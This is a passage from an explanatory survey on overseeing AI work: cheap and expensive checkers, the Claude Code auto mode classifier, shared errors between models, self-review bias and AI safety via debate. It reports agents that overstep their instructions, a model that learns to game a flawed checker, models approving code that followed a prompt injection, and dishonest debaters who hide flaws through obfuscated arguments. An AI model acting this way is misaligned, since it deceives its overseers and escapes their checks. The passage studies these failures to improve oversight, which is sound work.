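### When the expensive check also makes mistakes

The example assumes that the expensive check is always right. Claude Code's auto mode shows what can happen when it isn't. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that reviews tool calls ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no in one token and is instructed to block if in doubt. Allowed calls go ahead, while blocked calls go to a slow stage, where the same model reconsiders them with time to reason. This version of the rule has only an upper threshold, since the fast stage can accept a call but can't finally reject one.

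The slow stage cut the false alarm rate on ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share of dangerous calls that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the slow stage released about 11% of the dangerous calls it received from the fast stage. If the expensive check in the bug-fix example released the same share of the 51 wrong fixes it received, about six more would get through, for a total of 20. The sample of 52 is small, but misses also roughly tripled in a test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

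A person may be an even less reliable final check. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. People may do better with fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users approve nearly all individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it and not because it is dangerous.

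Deferring more cases to the expensive check can even make the results worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The cheap check was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a model that is already running, and the expensive check was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash produced fewer errors than sending all of them, but the error rate rose when deferrals went past the best point. Presumably the probe was more reliable than Flash on the cases where its scores were most extreme. The margins of error were wide, and the probe classified users' requests, not an agent's work.

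### Adjusting the thresholds as outputs arrive

A team may not know whether its checker's scores are calibrated, and calibration can change when the worker switches to a different kind of task. Kiyani and colleagues therefore developed Selective Strong Verification, an algorithm that doesn't need calibrated scores. The team chooses target rates for wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, and the algorithm adjusts the two thresholds after each expensive check.

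The algorithm has a cheap score for every output, but it can determine whether an output was right only when the expensive check runs. If it sent only outputs with middle scores to that check, it would never detect mistakes among the outputs it accepted. It therefore also sends a small random share of the outputs it would otherwise accept or reject. In the bug-fix example, auditing 5% of these would add about 43 expensive checks and raise the bill from $170 to about $213.

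Each expensive check leads to one of these adjustments:

- If the output was wrong and scored above the upper threshold, the algorithm raises that threshold.
- If the output was wrong and scored lower, the algorithm lowers the upper threshold slightly.
- If the output was right and scored below the lower threshold, the algorithm lowers that threshold.
- If the output was right and scored higher, the algorithm raises the lower threshold slightly.

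With a target of 10%, the large adjustments are nine times the size of the small ones, so they balance only at the target rate, when one in ten wrong outputs scores above the upper threshold. Each audited output also represents similar outputs that nobody audited, so with a 5% audit rate it counts 20 times. If the basic step is 0.01, an audit that finds a wrong output raises the upper threshold by 0.18, while a wrong output from the middle lowers it by 0.001.

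The guarantee holds for any sequence of outputs, however bad the cheap checker is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the wrong acceptance rate is no higher than the target plus

(1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq),

where N is the number of wrong outputs so far, q is the audit rate and η is the basic step. The same formula covers wrong rejections, with N as the number of right outputs.

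This extra allowance shrinks slowly. With a 5% audit rate, a step of 0.01 and 95% confidence, it is still above 1 after 200 wrong outputs, so the guarantee is useless for the 1,000 bug fixes. It falls to five percentage points after about 77,000 wrong outputs, or 385,000 total outputs if a fifth are wrong. More audits help, but they reduce the savings.

In the experiments, the error rates settled much closer to their targets than this. With targets of 5%, the final rates on the MATH problems were between 4.3% and 5.3%. But the researchers used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different difficulty levels, and a team with a new kind of task wouldn't know the best settings in advance.

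They also tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where it checked each move that GPT-4o-mini proposed:

| Method | Accuracy | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm, 10% targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 5% targets, the algorithm used 61% fewer expensive checks and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. It saved less on the hardest MATH problems, where the cheap scores were less informative. On those problems it reached 60% accuracy with 2 expensive checks per problem, while running the expensive check on every answer reached 63.5% with 2.8. Both expensive checks had access to the correct answers, which a maintainer reviewing a bug fix doesn't have. The guarantee defines an error as a disagreement with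 the expensive check, so it doesn't cover that check's own mistakes.

### Choosing among several cheap checkers

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to a team that has several cheap checkers and doesn't know which is best. For each output, its algorithm, OMVV, picks one checker at random, with better odds for those that have done well so far. Only that checker runs, and each checker has its own pair of thresholds.

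OMVV also uses agreement among the worker's answers. The worker gives five answers to each question, and OMVV counts how many of the other four agree with the one it is judging. It combines this count with the checker's score, using a formula that it refits as expensive verdicts come in.

A checker's odds of being used depend on its price and on how far its combined score was from the truth. The price is known in advance, but the error can be measured only when OMVV has used that checker and the expensive check has run. As in the single-checker method, OMVV gives extra weight to results it was unlikely to get. After each output, it reduces the odds of using checkers with high estimated losses.

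Hajihashemi and Shen prove a similar limit on the two error rates. They also prove a limit on how much OMVV's total loss can exceed that of the best single checker chosen with hindsight. On average, this extra loss grows no faster than the square root of the number of outputs, so the limit on the extra loss per output halves when the stream becomes four times as long.

OMVV was tested with two small Qwen models, which cost 10% and 20% as much as the expensive check, and compared with the single-checker method run on each model. The target for both error rates was 20%.

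| Questions | Accuracy, better single checker | Accuracy, OMVV | Wrong acceptances, single checkers | Wrong acceptances, OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.8% | 73.3% | 77% and 58% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0% | 85.5% | 56% and 84% | 18% |
| Trivia | 80.5% | 83.3% | 40% and 33% | 20% |
| Algebra | 93.8% | 96.7% | 48% and 26% | 14% |

OMVV cost 63% to 74% less than running the expensive check on every answer would have, but only 2% to 10% less than the cheaper of the single-checker runs. Its main advantage was accepting fewer wrong answers. On MATH, it chose the smaller model 55% of the time for easy problems and 19% for hard ones, without being given difficulty labels.

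The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing between checkers. The single-checker method uses only the checker's own score, and on MATH both Qwen models scored wrong answers at about 0.83 on average. Agreement among the five answers may have contributed more to the improvement than the second checker did.

The single-checker runs also show that the guarantee can be very weak over a short stream. They exceeded the 20% target for wrong acceptances on all four sets of questions, once by more than 60 percentage points. This is consistent with the proof, because each stream had at most 3,000 answers and the allowance can be very large at that length.

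### Rare and severe failures

Even when the algorithm meets its targets, it controls only the average error rate. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the algorithm uses only the score and not the content of the output. Suppose four of the 200 wrong fixes would delete customers' data. All four could be among the 14 that the harness accepts, and the wrong acceptance rate would still be 7%. With 5% random audits, the chance of catching at least one of the four is about 19%.

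Measures of calibration can hide the same problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that these measures don't register actions that models take very rarely. If a checker gives ten disastrous outputs out of 100,000 a score of 0.99, those ten add at most about 0.0001 to its expected calibration error.

Severe failures may also share a cause that makes the checker wrongly confident that all of them are acceptable. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the auto mode classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

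Setting a separate target for each type of output would help with common types, but a rare type produces too few examples for the algorithm to learn from. A team can instead ignore the score and decide by the type of action. Anthropic does this with data leaks, which its auto mode classifier is designed never to approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the bug-fix example, the team could send every fix that touches stored data to the expensive check. Thirty such fixes would add at most $30 to the bill.

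### A worker trained to score well

The thresholds also assume that a high score keeps the same meaning, which may stop being true if developers use the score to train the worker. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two. By the end, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. (The prompts contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, so the shortcut was easy to find.)

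This failure would look like success to a team using two thresholds, because more outputs would score above the upper threshold, fewer would need the expensive check, and the bill would fall towards $20 per 1,000. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the outputs and the checker's verdicts can't reveal the problem, because the record would look the same if every accepted output were correct. Detecting it requires outside information, such as an audit. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

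Selective Strong Verification would eventually detect the change through its random audits and raise the upper threshold. But if wrong outputs now score as high as right ones, no threshold can separate them. With both targets at 10%, the algorithm could accept about 10% of outputs and reject about 10%, but would have to send the other 80% to the expensive check. The team would still meet its targets but lose most of the savings. Even this depends on the tricks that get wrong outputs past the cheap check not working on the expensive one.

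## Whether the checker should be a different model from the worker

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the worker, so many developers want the two to come from different companies. But models from different companies also share many mistakes, and how good the checker is often matters more than who made it.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose the worker misses 20% of the faults that could end up in its bug fixes, and the checker would also miss 20% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 20%, and the checker is useless. A standard formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models, covers the cases in between. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of faults that both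 miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two miss rates of 20%, this comes to 4% + 16% × ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Faults both miss | Share of the worker's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A less independent checker can be the better choice if it misses fewer faults. A checker that misses 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.4, leaves 6.8% undetected, compared with 7.8% for one that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.1.

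Correlation matters even more when a team stacks many checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail at once. A team therefore has to count those cases directly.

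### How often models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so CAPA removes the agreement that chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

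For example, take two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, CAPA is about 0.36. A score of 0 means they agree no more than models with unrelated mistakes would, and 1 is the maximum. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects their confidence.

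Goel and colleagues gave nine models free-text answers from 39 models to judge without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

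This can happen without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge and will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, even though the procedure leaves no room for preference.

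Both teams found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with other companies' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Coming from the same company added about two percentage points to this figure, and a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than five. In a larger dataset, coming from the same company added about seven points, and accuracy added just over one. Models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions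 that both got wrong.

These figures come from multiple-choice tests, where a model has only a few ways to be wrong. Reviewers of a bug fix can miss or invent faults in many more ways, so the percentages don't apply directly to code review.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a checker from a different family (a line of related models from one developer) solves the problem. They used probes to read from the activations of 15 open models whether each model treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With another kind of probe, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. In the 20% example, a fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses from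 9.8% to 8.2%. The rate at which both models accepted the same false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team would learn much more by testing its own pair than by knowing who made the models. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), vision-language models showed a similar drop in correlation, from 0.67 within families to 0.53 across them.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A team could ask two reviewers whether a fix handles an empty table correctly and, separately, whether it fails to. This gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one look as if they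 are right.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model acting as judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse these two explanations. A better test compares how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to the answers' content or style.

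The evidence that models favour others from the same family is weaker. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with other judges, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on those from its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference in any of the three families it examined.

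Whether a model accepts its own wrong answers matters more for a checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check solutions from themselves, their own family and other families on nine sets of problems. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if the worker kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. The improvement was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

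Some of this may have little to do with bias. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes are harder for any checker to catch, and a strong model that checks itself faces those mistakes. Lu and colleagues add that some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check has fewer errors left to find. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions. Still, checkers accepted more wrong answers from workers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the checker and worker came from different model families.

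### A fresh context and different instructions

A team can make a check more independent without changing the model by running it in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code changes and other actions, either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. In one coding test, models in a new conversation rated a working change above a faulty one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when models rated the change in the turn after they made it, and to 89% when they rated it in the same response. In another test, models that stayed in the conversation were five times as likely as those in a new one to approve code that had followed a prompt injection.

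Simply telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect, so the leniency seems to come from the conversation itself. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. The leniency was much weaker, or absent, when another model had produced the action. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on stored examples from other models may therefore overestimate how well it will work.

A new session seems to help less when the reviewer's job is to list faults. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had Claude review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Reviews in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for reviews in the original session. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Perhaps a request to list faults already makes the model critical, whereas a request for a rating leaves more room for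 leniency. A checker in a new session can still adopt the worker's point of view as it reads the transcript, as METR's analysis agents did.

Changing the checker's instructions has had mixed effects. Khullar and colleagues found that phrases such as "judge this fairly" changed the ratings only slightly. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a fuller review prompt raised the share of correct programs that Claude Haiku rejected by 7.8 percentage points, but by only 1.9 points for the stronger Claude Opus. Instructions can make a checker stricter without making it better at telling good code from bad.

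A related option is to change what the reviewer sees. In a follow-up in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) showed reviewer models from OpenAI and Google only the finished work, without the original request. F1 rose by two to three points for the two weaker reviewers and stayed the same for the strongest, but Song didn't test whether the gains could be due to chance. A reviewer without the request also can't tell whether the work does what the user asked for.

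### One developer's log

The case for a different model often comes from developers' experience. For *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) went through five weeks of logs and found 51 reviews in which Codex, Grok or Gemini examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timeout, and another let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

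These are real bugs, and catching them was worth the extra reviews. But we can't tell from the log whether a different model was needed, because paddo didn't run a second Claude review on the same changes. Another Claude review might have found many of the same bugs, especially as the first had run at medium effort. Some of the 51 reviews also covered the same change. The serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so a few bugs may not have existed when Claude reviewed the code. And if paddo asked for a second opinion mainly on risky changes, the rate would be higher than for ordinary work.

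paddo's benchmark is better evidence of blind spots because it repeats the same tasks. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. But this measures how well the models write code, which may differ from how well they review it. On another change, no model from any company passed. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, also prefers reviewers from another family but acknowledges that they can make the same mistake.

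Other developers have good reasons to stay within one family. The best available reviewer may come from the same company, and a company can train its own model for review, as Trębacz and colleagues did at OpenAI. OpenAI's reviewer checks every internal change, including those written by the same model. In two same-family pairs tested in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, one of them Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, the stronger model rejected far fewer correct programs than the weaker one (3.8% against 18.6%, and 9.4% against 18.4%).

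A reviewer may also be better at recognizing tools from its own model family. In Song's follow-up, other companies' models raised 1,995 false alarms. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged as nonexistent a feature or tool specific to the model that wrote the work.

### Controlled comparisons

Song's follow-up includes the comparison missing from paddo's log. A Claude review in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85. But on the 29 items where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, so GPT-5.4 may have just been the better reviewer. Most of Claude's reviews in that comparison were also in English, and the scoring program searched for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

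The best reviewer also depended on the material. On code, a new Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 42.1%, compared with 24.5% for a new Claude session.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the first model's program and returned a final version without running any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed:

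| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When each model reviewed programs written by the other company's model, Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke 5 that worked, while GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. GPT-5.5 also got most of the benefit of Claude's review by reviewing its own work. A difference in ability could explain these results, since Claude was much better at writing the programs and no combination with a reviewer did better than Claude alone. The design may have caused some of the damage, because the reviewer always had to submit a whole program and could replace working code, which a reviewer that only leaves comments can't do.

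Self-review can also be too harsh. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave three reviewers the same 100 answers that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had written to olympiad mathematics problems:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same Gemini model | 85% | 35% | 58 |
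| gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52 |

Gemini wrongly rejected 18 of its own correct answers. It kept 15 unchanged anyway, but its revisions made the other 3 wrong. The OpenAI model caught fewer mistakes but was much more selective. Its lead over self-review in final accuracy, 64 against 58, could be due to chance. The test also used only one reviewer from each outside family, so it can't separate the effect of family from that of ability.

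Using a different model as the reviewer didn't help when that model was weak. Reviews by Llama 3.1 8B doubled the number of tokens used but didn't change any final answers. In Song's follow-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, had an F1 of 24.0% when it saw the request and 27.0% when it didn't, both below the 28.6% for Claude in a new session. A team with a small budget would probably do better to run a capable model again in a fresh context than to add a weak one from another company.

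## How a debate between models is set up, and why honesty should win

A judged debate lets the model that produced an answer reply to its critic, which the reviews of finished work in the previous section did not. The critic can then respond, and a judge, often weaker than both models, decides between them. The exchange is meant to narrow the disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to check.

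### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Their game has five rules:

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each model states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
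5. Each model's reward depends only on winning, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

The fifth rule makes the game zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both are honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two models that share a reward could agree on a falsehood.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In this literature, an honest debater is one that argues for the correct answer. If the claim holds, a model that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that true answers win. After training, it can answer without a debate. Experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds for a given kind of question.

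"AI Safety via Debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its main example. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after two statements would choose Bali without having thought of the passport, and one who stopped after three would choose Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate should therefore end only when the losing side has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

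Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using images of handwritten digits instead of arguments. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two players chose three pixels each, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. That rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit beforehand. The players found their moves by a long search with full access to the judge, so the test shows how well debate works with nearly perfect play on an easy task.

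### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Consider an invented calculation that starts with 7 and has 16 steps, each of which multiplies the current number by 3 and keeps the last two digits. The correct result is 47. Suppose one model, the proposer, claims 57 because it gives a false value at step 12 and calculates correctly from there. The other model, the opponent, has done the whole calculation and disagrees.

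In each round, the proposer has to state the value halfway through the disputed steps, and the opponent has to say which half contains a mistake. This saves the judge from doing 16 multiplications.

| Disputed steps | Proposer's claim | Proposer's halfway value | Half the opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 leads to 57 | 27 at step 8 | Second |
| 9 to 16 | 27 leads to 57 | 97 at step 12 | First |
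| 9 to 12 | 27 leads to 97 | 43 at step 10 | Second |
| 11 to 12 | 43 leads to 97 | 29 at step 11 | Second |
| 12 | 29 leads to 97 | – | – |

The judge multiplies 29 by 3, gets 87 instead of 97, and declares the opponent the winner. Other halfway values wouldn't have helped the proposer, because any 16 steps from 7 to 57 must include at least one false step. If the proposer had claimed 47 and given true values throughout, the judge would have ended up checking a correct step, whichever half the opponent disputed each round. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so 16 steps take four rounds and a million take about 20.

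Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers in a huge range. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether one particular number is prime.

Arguments about code can narrow in a similar way, even though they have no numbered steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large code change. The opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the proposer traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The opponent then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can look up the installed version without reading the rest of the change.

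### Why a weak judge can settle so much

Complexity theory sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. To borrow its results, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions such a judge can settle with different kinds of help:

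| What the judge sees | The answer is "yes" if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | The judge's own calculation says yes | P |
| One written proof | Some proof convinces the judge | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Some statement convinces the judge whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| A long series of statements and replies | The first side has a convincing statement at every turn, whatever the replies | PSPACE |

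A sudoku belongs in the second row, because a completed grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. A harder kind of question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, with a limit on the number of turns. One winning game doesn't prove it, since the loser might have played badly. A written proof would normally have to cover every possible reply at every turn, which soon makes it too long to read. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, because the first player will win if they can force a win. The judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

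PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, according to the standard view, much more. Irving and colleagues show that for every problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer by judging a polynomial-length debate between perfect players.

Perfect play is a strong assumption, because both debaters need unlimited computation to always find the best available statement. The judge must also get the final check right. The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but human judges have their own habits. The halving method also needs each step to have only one correct result. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest proposer can choose outcomes that are each plausible but extremely unlikely together.

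Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They don't show that nearly perfect play is nearly honest, or that training will produce such play. They worry, for example, that two models could learn to be honest and then lose the ability to expose falsehoods, which would let falsehoods start winning again.

### How much the judge has to read

In *AI safety via debate*, the judge has to do little work compared with the debaters, but the theorem doesn't quantify that work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge can read from the question and the debate and still reach the right verdict.

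Their main tool is cross-examination. The proposer writes out every intermediate result at once instead of halving the dispute, and the opponent points to one that doesn't follow. In the example above, the proposer would write 16 values and the opponent would write "step 12". The judge would then read only the values at steps 11 and 12.

For a calculation made of s elementary logic operations, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. The logarithm is the cost of reading which operation the opponent disputes, and the other three bits are that operation's two inputs and its output. For a trillion operations this comes to 43 bits. There is also a lower limit. If the answer depends on every bit of a question that is n bits long, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems debate can settle efficiently are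 exactly those for which the judge's reading grows only in proportion to log n. (Strictly, this is a slight extension of PSPACE that allows some fixed advice for each length of question.)

The judge reads only 43 bits, but that number is a poor measure of a person's effort. Most of the bits only give the location of the disputed operation, and the hard part for a human judge is usually understanding the claim there. The proposer also has to write out a trillion values. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and it doesn't show whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

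### When the honest side can't do the work

An honest debater may need more computation than any real model has. In the worked example, the opponent had to know the true value at step 8 to decide which half to dispute. Working out the halfway value is easy in a 16-step calculation but infeasible in one with 2¹⁰⁰ steps and no shortcut. Irving and colleagues' theorem covers such calculations only because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computation.

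Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reply by limiting debate to problems that a person could settle by following a long but feasible set of instructions, with human judgments needed at some of the steps. The proposer writes out the whole procedure, the opponent checks it and disputes a step, and a person judges only that step. The side with the correct answer can then expect the larger reward even if it is limited to a feasible amount of computation and the other side isn't. In debates of this kind, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the debaters' computation grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the number of human judgments grows more slowly than the problem.

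The drawback is that the proposer can no longer give a short argument and expand only the disputed part. For a code change, it would have to document how every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Expanding only the disputed part is called recursive debate, and it has a different weakness, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both models know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The proposer divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which, and there is no known efficient way to do that. It has to guess, and the proposer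 divides the chosen range into ten again. After five rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the false claim every time is one in 100,000.

The problem doesn't arise under the assumptions of the 2018 theorem, because an opponent with unlimited computation would factor the number. But Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had appeared in experiments without anyone planning them.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to address this problem. The proposer, here called the prover, still breaks its claim into parts, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true, rather than find the false one. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate repeats on that part until what remains is small enough for a person to judge. If the prover was right about the direction, it gains in proportion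 to the estimator's error, and otherwise it loses.

In the example, the estimator can give "prime" a probability of zero and still give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. To simplify, suppose a person could check a range directly. If the prover picks a range at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would have to locate the factor. The prover also gets an initial reward that depends on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's overall probability, and "prime" earns nothing here, so the false claim now loses when neither side can find the flaw.

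Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator with about as much computation as the prover can keep a dishonest prover's undeserved reward close to zero. An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its parts can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. By contrast, ρ is 100 for a chain of 100 steps that fails if any step fails, because doubts of 1% about each step can add up to certain failure. An estimator could defeat even a correct chain of this kind by raising 100 small doubts, because the prover would earn too little by correcting any one of them.

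The protocol therefore rejects some sound arguments, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Many mathematical proofs and computer programs are chains of this kind, but the prover needs only one stable way to present its case. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) extends the approach with a protocol in which the honest side wins if the argument can be broken down in some way that isn't too sensitive to errors in the parts.

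The estimator's work also grows very quickly with the number of parts. The bound contains the factor 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The ten ranges in the example would therefore already be too many. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three of the authors found and repaired with a new definition of stability. The idea is promising, but its guarantees are recent and their conditions are hard to check for an argument in ordinary language.

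### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

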